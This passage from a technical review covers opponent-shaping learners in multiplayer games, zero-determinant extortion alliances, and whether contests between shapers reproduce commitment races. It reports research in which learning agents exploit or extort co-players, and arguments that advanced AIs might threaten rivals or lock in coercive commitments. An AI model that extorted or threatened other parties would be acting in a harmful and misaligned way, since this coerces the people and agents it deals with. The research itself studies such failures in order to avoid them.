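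In each of four games, one SHAPER or LOLA agent played with naive learners. With three players, SHAPER exploited its co-players in every game, and total payoffs were mostly higher than in groups of naive learners. Its advantage shrank as the groups grew, until neither shaping method produced better outcomes for the group than naive learning. SHAPER had the most trouble in the stag hunt and in a tragedy of the commons, where cooperation is beneficial only if enough players join.

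Group size wasn't the only cause, because the five-player version of the commons game was also easier than the four-player version. Both versions require three cooperators, and players choosing at random would reach that number 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% in a group of five.

Souly and colleagues then added more SHAPERs, with different effects in each game:

- In the snowdrift game, where one player has to clear the road for everybody, extra SHAPERs raised total payoffs. They found it easier to settle which naive learner would do the shovelling.
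- In the prisoner's dilemma, total payoffs were highest when about a third of the players were SHAPERs. When SHAPERs were in the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.
- In the stag hunt and the commons game, two SHAPERs in a group of three divided the roles, with one cooperating and the other defecting. In larger groups they failed to coordinate.

The one-third figure matches the share of reciprocators needed to make cooperation worthwhile for a naive learner. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises each other player's by 2. By the same calculation as in the public-goods game, k full reciprocators return 2k/(n − k) to a naive learner that cooperates, which exceeds the 1 it gives up once k is more than n/3. The match may be a coincidence, since the SHAPERs exploited their co-players more than they reciprocated.

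The evolutionary algorithm kept the most successful groups of these SHAPERs, and no SHAPER ever played with a member of another group. That should have made coordination easier, so separately trained shapers might do worse in the games where these SHAPERs failed.

### Advantage Alignment in groups

Advantage Alignment, which sustained cooperation between two language models, extends to groups with a small change. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace agent 1's advantage with

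A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) (A²ₜ + A³ₜ + … + Aⁿₜ)

The first bracket, agent 1's own record so far, is the same as with two agents. The second bracket now sums the current advantages of all the other agents.

With only two agents, any reward or punishment goes to the agent that earned it. In a group, the first bracket is a single number that applies equally to every co-player. If agent 2 has been helpful and agent 3 harmful, the rule makes agent 1 kinder to both or harsher to both. Agent 1 therefore reciprocates towards the group as a whole, and a free rider benefits from the goodwill that others earn.

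Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in Commons Harvest, a simulation in which seven agents pick apples from six patches. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, and each agent sees only its immediate surroundings. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and no other method exceeded 0.94. The copies kept more patches alive for longer. But the scores are for the best of ten training runs, and the agents were no longer learning during the evaluation. The results show that the trained policy copes with two exploiters, but they don't show whether it can change how exploiters learn.

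The method's largest economic test is in Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*. It uses InvestESG, a simulation with five companies and three investors by default. Over 100 simulated years, companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Mitigation is a public good, because one company's spending lowers the risk of heat, drought and heavy rain for every company.

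The simulator's original settings produced hardly any dilemma. Even investors who cared almost exclusively about environmental and social scores ended up with much the same outcome. Duque and colleagues proved, for a simplified version, that a dilemma arises only when mitigation is moderately effective. If it is too weak, nobody should pay for it, and if it is strong enough, companies pay out of self-interest. In the full simulation, they multiplied mitigation's effectiveness by 70 to produce a clear dilemma. The original value came from an estimate of the cost of limiting warming to 1.5°C, so the results are more informative about learning algorithms than about climate policy.

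In the modified simulation, Advantage Alignment agents ended with the highest total wealth. They spent less on mitigation than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning but reached the same final climate risk, because they spent when the risk was rising. Duque and colleagues also varied the number of agents from two to ten. Agents trained to maximise everyone's summed payoff failed to find the best outcome when there were more than two companies and two investors, but Advantage Alignment agents still found it. This is likely because each agent's effect on the total is harder to isolate when more agents contribute to it.

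Every agent in this study used Advantage Alignment, so none was steering a naive learner or a rival with a different method. All the companies shared one set of network weights and all the investors shared another, which made it hard for any single company to free-ride. The ordinary learners in the main comparison did not share weights, because sharing made them perform worse.

Some of the cooperation may not come from shaping. If agent 1 estimated its payoffs perfectly, its past advantages would average zero. But while it is improving, its estimates lag, so its results tend to exceed them and the first bracket is positive on average. The rule then adds a share of the others' advantages to agent 1's own, much as if agent 1 were partly maximising the group's total. Duque and colleagues suggest that this early bias keeps agents from falling into defection before they have learned to reciprocate.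 If payoffs were falling, the estimates would lag in the other direction and the rule would encourage agents to hurt each other, which might speed up a group's slide into defection.

### What one player or an alliance can enforce

The theory of extortion gives another measure of how influence changes with group size. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, studied strategies that guarantee the relation

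others' average payoff = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l

whatever the others do. The player chooses the slope s and the baseline l, within limits set by the game. An extortioner sets l to the payoff for mutual defection and s between 0 and 1 (⅓ in the earlier two-player example). A player who cooperates with a probability equal to the share of others who just cooperated has a slope of 1, and earns exactly the others' average. This proportional tit-for-tat works in a group of any size, and it is the full reciprocator from the public-goods example.

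Stronger forms of control weaken as groups grow. In the public-goods game with r = 1.6, an extortioner facing one opponent can claim any multiple of the opponent's gain. With two opponents the limit is 16 times their average gain, with four it is 4.6 times and with nine it is 3.3 times. An unconditional defector reaches the same limits when everyone else cooperates. In a group of five, for example, the defector earns 1.28 and each cooperator earns 0.28, a ratio of 4.6. An extortioner therefore cannot claim a larger multiple than a free-rider could. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* also finds that adding participants weakens a single player's control.

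An alliance can restore it. Hilbe and colleagues proved that if k players use the same strategy, they can extort without limit once

k/n ≥ (r − 1)/r

At r = 1.6 the threshold is 37.5%, or four players out of ten, whatever the size of the group. But an extortionate alliance gives the outsiders only a collective reason to cooperate, because a single outsider can still gain by defecting while the others cooperate. For slopes between 0 and 1, the payoff relation implies that an outsider who contributes a unit gets back at most r/(n − k), the same as under proportional tit-for-tat. With four allies in a group of ten, that is 0.27 for each unit contributed.

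This matters for Meulemans and colleagues' explanation of how two extortioners push each other into cooperating. In a pair, any extortioner with a positive slope gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. In a group of n players where all the others extort with the same slope s, the remaining player has a reason to cooperate only if s exceeds (n − 2)/(n − 1). Each extortioner must therefore claim less than twice the others' average gain in a group of three, and less than 1.125 times in a group of ten. Greedier extortioners would give each other no incentive to cooperate, so mutual extortion leads to cooperation less reliably in large groups.

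Hilbe and colleagues also considered generous alliances, which take mutual cooperation as the baseline and bear more than their share of any shortfall. In simulated games with seven players, r = 3 and randomly chosen outsiders, extortionate alliances did best relative to the outsiders. Large enough generous alliances earned the most in absolute terms, because retaliating against outsiders also hurts fellow allies. But outsiders earn at least as much as the members of a generous alliance, so players are tempted to stay outside. Once the alliance passes a critical size, outsiders do best by being generous too, but the theory doesn't explain how an alliance would grow that large.

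Some games limit how much even a large alliance can gain relative to outsiders. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player must pay a cost c so that everyone receives a benefit b, and no alliance can secure more than b/(b − c) times the outsiders' gain. The SHAPERs did well in the similar snowdrift game because they had an easier task. A shaper only has to influence the learners it meets, whereas an alliance that enforces a payoff relation must make it hold against every possible strategy.

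The researchers formed the coalitions in these learning experiments, either by evolving shapers in groups or by giving agents shared weights. Shapers with separate owners would first have to decide whether to join a coalition.

### Higher orders in a group

None of these group experiments modelled co-players at successive orders of learning awareness. The tandem with n riders suggests what to expect. If each rider assumes that all the others are one order below it, the recursion for two riders still applies, with α replaced by α(n − 1). Successive orders therefore converge only if

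α < 3/(8(n − 1))

The limit is 0.375 for two riders, 0.19 for three, 0.09 for five and 0.04 for ten. It falls because each rider has to account for the combined response of all the others, and small errors about each one add up to a large error about the total. In games where the influence between any two players shrinks as the group grows, the limit may fall more slowly.

When the orders converge, higher orders help more than they do in a pair. For three riders at a look-ahead rate of α = 0.1, the limit of the sequence gives each rider −0.84, compared with −3.05 for LOLA and −0.33 for naive learning. At the same rate, adding a fifth rider stops the orders from converging.

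## Do contests between shapers reproduce commitment races?

Riders on a tandem can each ease off when the others fail to yield, however many riders there are. In a commitment race, the parties deliberately give up that freedom. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that if a bargainer can no longer back down and the other side knows it, the other side must either give way or accept a result that is bad for both. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Vincent Crawford, 1982) shows that when two bargainers both try this without knowing whether their commitments will hold, they can reach an impasse even if both act rationally.

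The incentives depend on how likely commitments are to hold. In chicken with Hutter's payoffs, both players get 30 if they both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 0 and the other gets 40. Suppose that an attempt to commit to going straight succeeds with probability q, and that any player who isn't committed swerves. If q is below ¼, each player does better by attempting to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. At q = 0.2 they average 24.4 instead of 30, but they crash only 4% of the time. If q is above ¼, a player gains from attempting only if the other doesn't, so each wants to commit before the other has tried. If both try anyway at q = 0.9, they average −20.4.

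### The argument for a race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, applied this reasoning to advanced AI. He argued that an agent that chooses only by expected consequences, ignoring how its options came about, will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and will itself give in to a credible threat. If two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

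Committing "first" here means committing before learning, or working out, what the other agent has committed to, regardless of clock time. An agent that thinks long enough to predict its rival's commitment will adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much, when it is most likely to choose badly. All the agents would benefit from learning more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

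Kokotajlo's main example is two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have received. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource, of which AI 2 can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 66.7 to AI 1 and 33.3 to AI 2. If each has committed to the standard that favours it, their claims add up to 116.7, and each regards the other's claim as bullying.

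This can happen even if neither AI is careless about fairness. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a simpler case in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out what the other has done.

The argument depends on five conditions:

- Committing earlier pays.
- The commitment binds.
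- The other party can see it and respond.
- Not knowing the other party's commitment is an advantage.
- Incompatible commitments are disastrous.

Kokotajlo presented his claims as tentative and said he was not certain the problem is a big one. He also had in mind agents that can rewrite their own code, whereas a shaper has only parameters, which its next update can change.

### Chicken between learners

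Hutter tested shapers in chicken using the transparent agents described earlier, which can simulate each other before they move. The agents learned for 1,000 steps at a real learning rate of 1. When both were naive, one learned to always go straight and the other to always swerve. Small differences in their starting parameters determined which agent did which, so the average payoff was 20.

The next table gives Hutter's results for exact LOLA at four look-ahead rates. Each entry is the payoff to the agent on the left, averaged over 100 experiments, with error bars of up to about 4.

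| Own rate | Rival at 1 | Rival at 3 | Rival at 10 | Rival at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.50 | 9.80 | 39.99 | 39.60 |
| 3 | 33.00 | 21.17 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 19.94 | 9.83 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 29.43 | 19.66 |

An agent at rate 3 gets 33.00 against an agent at rate 1, which gets 9.80. But an agent at rate 10, which looks much further ahead, gets nothing against one at rate 1. As in the prisoner's dilemma, Hutter attributes this to forecasts that reach too far ahead.

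An owner choosing among these rates would reject 10 and 30, because a rate of 3 earns more against every rival. With 10 and 30 eliminated, 3 also earns more than 1 in both remaining columns. So the escalation stops at a moderate rate, and two owners who choose 3 get 21.17 each. That is about what naive learners get, and far below the 30 each would get if both swerved.

In this table, the agents are mostly competing over which of them will swerve, and crashes are a smaller problem. The two payoffs in any pairing add up to between 39 and 45, close to the 40 they total when one agent goes straight and the other swerves. Hutter found some intermediate rates at which two exact LOLA agents were most likely to both swerve. But at the four rates in the table, agents paired at equal rates averaged at most 22.5 each.

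Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) gave a similar ranking in its exact form. An agent at rate 1 got nothing against a rival at rate 3 but 37.59 against a rival at rate 30. The agent at rate 3 won by learning to stop simulating its rival and to go straight regardless. Hutter compares this to the driver in chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. When both SOS agents had equal rates, their outcomes didn't differ significantly from those of naive learners.

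Hutter also tried an endlessly repeated game of chicken, in which agents respond to the previous round instead of a simulation. Both agents swerved more often in this version, across a wide range of look-ahead rates.

### What makes learners crash

The crashes appeared when Hutter replaced the exact calculation with the original first-order approximation. At high look-ahead rates, both LOLA and SOS pairs then ended up going straight at each other.

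A smaller version of the game shows how the approximation can do this. Let each agent have a single parameter, its log-odds of going straight, where 0 means a 50% chance and larger numbers mean a higher chance. Both start at 0, with a learning rate of 1 and a look-ahead rate of 10. The two versions of LOLA then take very different first steps:

| | First-order LOLA | Exact LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | −2.5 | |
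| Anticipation | 62.5 | |
| Shaping | 312.5 | |
| Total step | 372.5 | 2.5 |

Both versions predict that the rival will lower its log-odds of going straight by 25, which makes it almost certain to swerve. Exact LOLA accounts for the fact that the rival's chance of going straight can't fall below zero, so pushing harder gains nothing more. The first-order version treats that chance as falling at its initial rate however large the step, so it greatly overestimates what pushing will achieve.

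After one step, the first-order agents are practically certain to go straight. The slope of their payoffs at that point is so close to zero that further learning can't change this, so they crash in every round from then on.

The exact agents make the same mistake, each expecting the other to yield. After one step, each goes straight 92% of the time, and they keep pushing for several more steps. But their parameters can still move, and the balance between them is unstable, so a small difference grows until one of them swerves.

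In this example, the contest makes both agents push, and they cannot reverse the push because of the approximation. The rest of Hutter's evidence fits this explanation, although his agents have more parameters.

The failure of SOS is more surprising, because Letcher and colleagues designed it to prevent arrogance. SOS keeps the update from opposing the LookAhead direction, but in the example that direction (−2.5 + 62.5 = 60) already points towards going straight. Hutter explains that SOS protects an agent from its own attempts at shaping but not from a bad forecast.

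Willi and colleagues found the same division in chicken, where a crash gives each player −100. SOS and first-order LOLA crashed at high look-ahead rates, while competitive gradient descent, COLA, and exact and higher-order LOLA swerved.

Inconsistent forecasts don't explain this pattern. At a look-ahead rate of 0.5, SOS had a consistency loss of 475, compared with 2,330 for competitive gradient descent and 4,320 for order-4 LOLA, yet the two methods with the larger losses swerved. COLA also swerved, with a loss of only 0.03, but evidently an agent didn't need a loss that low to avoid a crash.

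The payoffs in that game made swerving an easy choice. Compared with swerving, going straight gets a player only 1 more if the other swerves and 99 less if the other doesn't. A player should therefore go straight only if it is more than 99% sure the other will swerve, whereas in Hutter's game 75% is enough. Methods that swerve when there is so little to gain might still go straight when there is more.

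### Would better reasoners avoid the race?

Some people expect highly capable agents to see the danger and coordinate. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky and disputes it. He accepts that superintelligences will usually solve problems that look impossible to people, but he doesn't think this is enough to conclude that they will solve this one. Kokotajlo responds that an agent may become wise enough to avoid a bad commitment only after the pressure to commit early has led it to make one.

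Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, and replies that software could bind itself more firmly than a person can, by changing its code, and could more easily prove it had done so. Reputation might also restrain software less than it restrains people, particularly if the software's threats were severe or its victims couldn't retaliate.

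The strength of the pressure to commit depends on what agents expect of each other. In Hutter's version of chicken, committing to go straight gives 40 against a rival that yields and −30 against one that has also committed. Waiting gives 30 if the rival waits too and 0 if the rival has committed. So committing is better only if the rival is more than 75% likely to yield. If at least a quarter of all agents were known never to yield, nobody else would have a reason to race. But refusing to yield doesn't help against a rival that has already committed, because the two agents would crash.

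Another proposal is to use updateless agents, which pick the policy that looks best according to their initial beliefs and follow it whatever they learn later. Rivals can't manipulate such an agent by committing first, because it ignores what they have done. But it may be stuck with beliefs it formed too early. Suppose two updateless agents each start out 80% sure that the other will yield. Each expects 26 from committing and 24 from waiting, so both commit and both get −30. If one had learned of the other's commitment before making its own, they would have avoided the crash, but that agent would have had to yield.

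For this reason, Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. Soto likewise suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, because they would be stuck with their early beliefs and would more often fail to coordinate. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) offers a partial correction. Under its proposal, an agent that becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered revises its initial beliefs and reconsiders its plan accordingly, so it can drop a commitment it made out of ignorance. This does not settle what happens when two agents are aware of all the same possibilities but started with different beliefs about each other.

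There is little evidence yet on how AI systems would behave. DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about one of the main remedies, even when given plenty of background material, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. His organisation has also run its first tests of whether models are willing to make commitments, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

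### Making commitments conditional

Agents that can read each other's code can also condition their commitments on each other's, as in program equilibrium. This works less well when the agents want different equilibria.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0. An assistant could run a flexible program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that never changes its demand. But if the first assistant thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance of meeting a flexible program, it does better to demand slot 1 unconditionally than to accept slot 2. The second assistant can reason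 the same way about slot 2. If both make unconditional demands, no meeting takes place, even though each assistant could read the other's code.

Their solution uses a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) proposed the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for people who send representatives to play a game for them. For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of winning the same as it would have been in the war. This avoids the destruction without requiring either side to demand less.

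DiGiovanni and colleagues build this into programs that can renegotiate. Each program has a default way of bargaining and a rule for improving on wasteful results. When two programs bargain, they first compute the result their defaults would produce. If both rules give the same improvement on that result, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they keep to their defaults. In the meeting example, one default would demand slot 1 and the other slot 2, and both rules could replace that failure with slot 3.

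DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an owner loses nothing by making its program willing to renegotiate, as long as the owner is certain that rivals won't punish this willingness, for example by making tougher demands. They also prove a stronger result for programs that can accept a range of improvements and adjust that range to what the other program accepts. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, each owner does at least as well by choosing a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

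In Hutter's version of chicken, that lowest payoff is 0, which a player gets by swerving when the other goes straight. The guarantee would therefore replace a crash, where each player gets −30, with an outcome where each gets 0. Offering this fallback seems safe because a rival whose aggressive bargaining fails gets no more than it would have by giving way. The fallback also gives each player much less than the 30 each would get if both swerved.

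The proof rests on strong assumptions about the agents. A plainer account, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), lists simultaneous commitments and perfect credibility among its requirements. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, though this still needs checking. He also says the algorithm behind the stronger guarantee needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The agents must also be able to verify how a rival would have bargained if they had refused to take part, which is harder than verifying what it will do.

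Another kind of safe improvement uses surrogate goals. An agent designs its successor to care slightly more about some new goal than about the original one, so that threats target the new goal. If a rival carries out such a threat, the original goal isn't harmed. DiGiovanni notes that this arguably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so the order of commitments may still matter.

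Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that agents can check by watching the game, without reading each other's code. One example is disarmament, where a player promises not to use certain actions. In chicken, two players who both promised to swerve would get 30 each. But a player who would otherwise have won would get 30 instead of 40, so the promises aren't a safe improvement, and that player has a reason to refuse.

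### Which remedies could learners acquire?

Training can produce conditional commitments. In the prisoner's dilemma, Hutter's agents learned policies resembling the fair bot, and the same policies were available to them in chicken. Against a fair bot that copies its opponent's simulated move 99.9% of the time, a player gets 30 by always swerving and almost −30 by always going straight. Always swerving is the best reply, so two fair bots are in equilibrium in chicken too, and each gets 30.

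The learners seldom learned a policy that would solve the problem. An agent in chicken can also do well by going straight regardless of its rival, as the winning SOS agent did, and the rival then does better by swerving than by going straight too. Both agents can therefore fail to learn such a policy even when it is available to them. Repeated play seems to help, since mutual swerving was more common in Hutter's repeated game.

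Safe Pareto improvements would be harder to learn from payoffs alone. Suppose two learners each have some probability of agreeing to replace a crash with a payoff of 0. The replacement happens only if both agree, so a learner whose rival never agrees gets no signal to start agreeing. If both sometimes agree, each gains a little by agreeing more often, but only in rounds that would otherwise end in a crash.

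The fallback causes a more serious problem if the learners can adjust their demands at the same time. Because it removes the crash, a learner whose rival goes straight gets 0 whether it swerves or goes straight, so it has no reason to give way. If the rival swerves, going straight gives 40 instead of 30. Two naive learners therefore both move towards going straight and end up with 0 each. Without the fallback, one of them would have learned to yield, and they would have averaged 20.

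DiGiovanni raises the same concern in general terms. He considers a condition that an agent should make the same demands it would have made if its rival had refused to take part. Ordinary training in a game that already includes the fallback would violate this condition. Designers could instead train the agents in the original game, fix their demands, and only then add the fallback, so that the safeguard would come from the order of these steps rather than from anything the agents learned.

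Learners could also acquire something like an updateless policy if training rewarded whole policies over many encounters. Such an agent might learn to ignore its rival's threats. But what it learned would depend on its training partners, just as an updateless agent's choice depends on its initial beliefs. If those partners usually yielded, it would learn to go straight.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

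Learners do benefit from being ahead. When two naive learners play chicken, one learner's small initial lean towards going straight can be enough to make the other learn to swerve. Looking further ahead than a rival also helps, but only up to a point. At rates of 10 and 30, an agent that tried to anticipate more of the contest did worse. Kokotajlo's argument gives no reason to expect this limit, which comes from the crude way these agents forecast learning.

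Whether an agent's parameters bind it depends on their values. Suppose an agent has one parameter and a learning rate of 1, and crashes every time it goes straight. If its log-odds of going straight are 5, a probability of 99.3%, its next step lowers the log-odds by about 0.2, so it can soon change course. If they are 20, it would need about 10 million steps to lower them by 1. An agent can therefore become committed without deciding to, by learning too far in one direction.

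Learners can often see each other better than people can. LOLA, for example, reads its rival's parameters. But when two agents update at the same time, neither can see the other's current step, much like DiGiovanni's two AIs, which lock in demands before they can verify each other's. The danger depends on how far an agent can move before it next observes its rival. An agent taking a step of 2.5 has time to notice that its rival isn't yielding, which it wouldn't have with a step of 372.5.

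The advantage of ignorance carries over least well. The winning SOS agent learned to stop simulating its rival when choosing a move, but its learning rule still used the rival's parameters. Refusing to simulate a LOLA agent also wouldn't deter it, because it always assumes that its rival is a naive learner it can influence. An agent that learns how others respond, such as M-FOS, might discover that it can't influence a stubborn rival, but only after trying.

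Incompatible pushes aren't always disastrous either. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that both insist on defecting get what naive learners would have got. But in chicken, or in a duopoly with two would-be leaders, both sides can lose everything they were competing for if they clash.

Kokotajlo's argument applies most directly to agents that finish learning before they meet. Suppose two owners each train an agent to play chicken against naive learners, so that it learns to go straight, and then freeze its weights. Neither owner knew what the other was training, but both agents are now committed to going straight and will crash every time they meet. If one owner let its agent keep learning, the agent could learn to swerve, but that owner would then get 0 while the other got 40, so each owner would rather have the other's agent keep learning.
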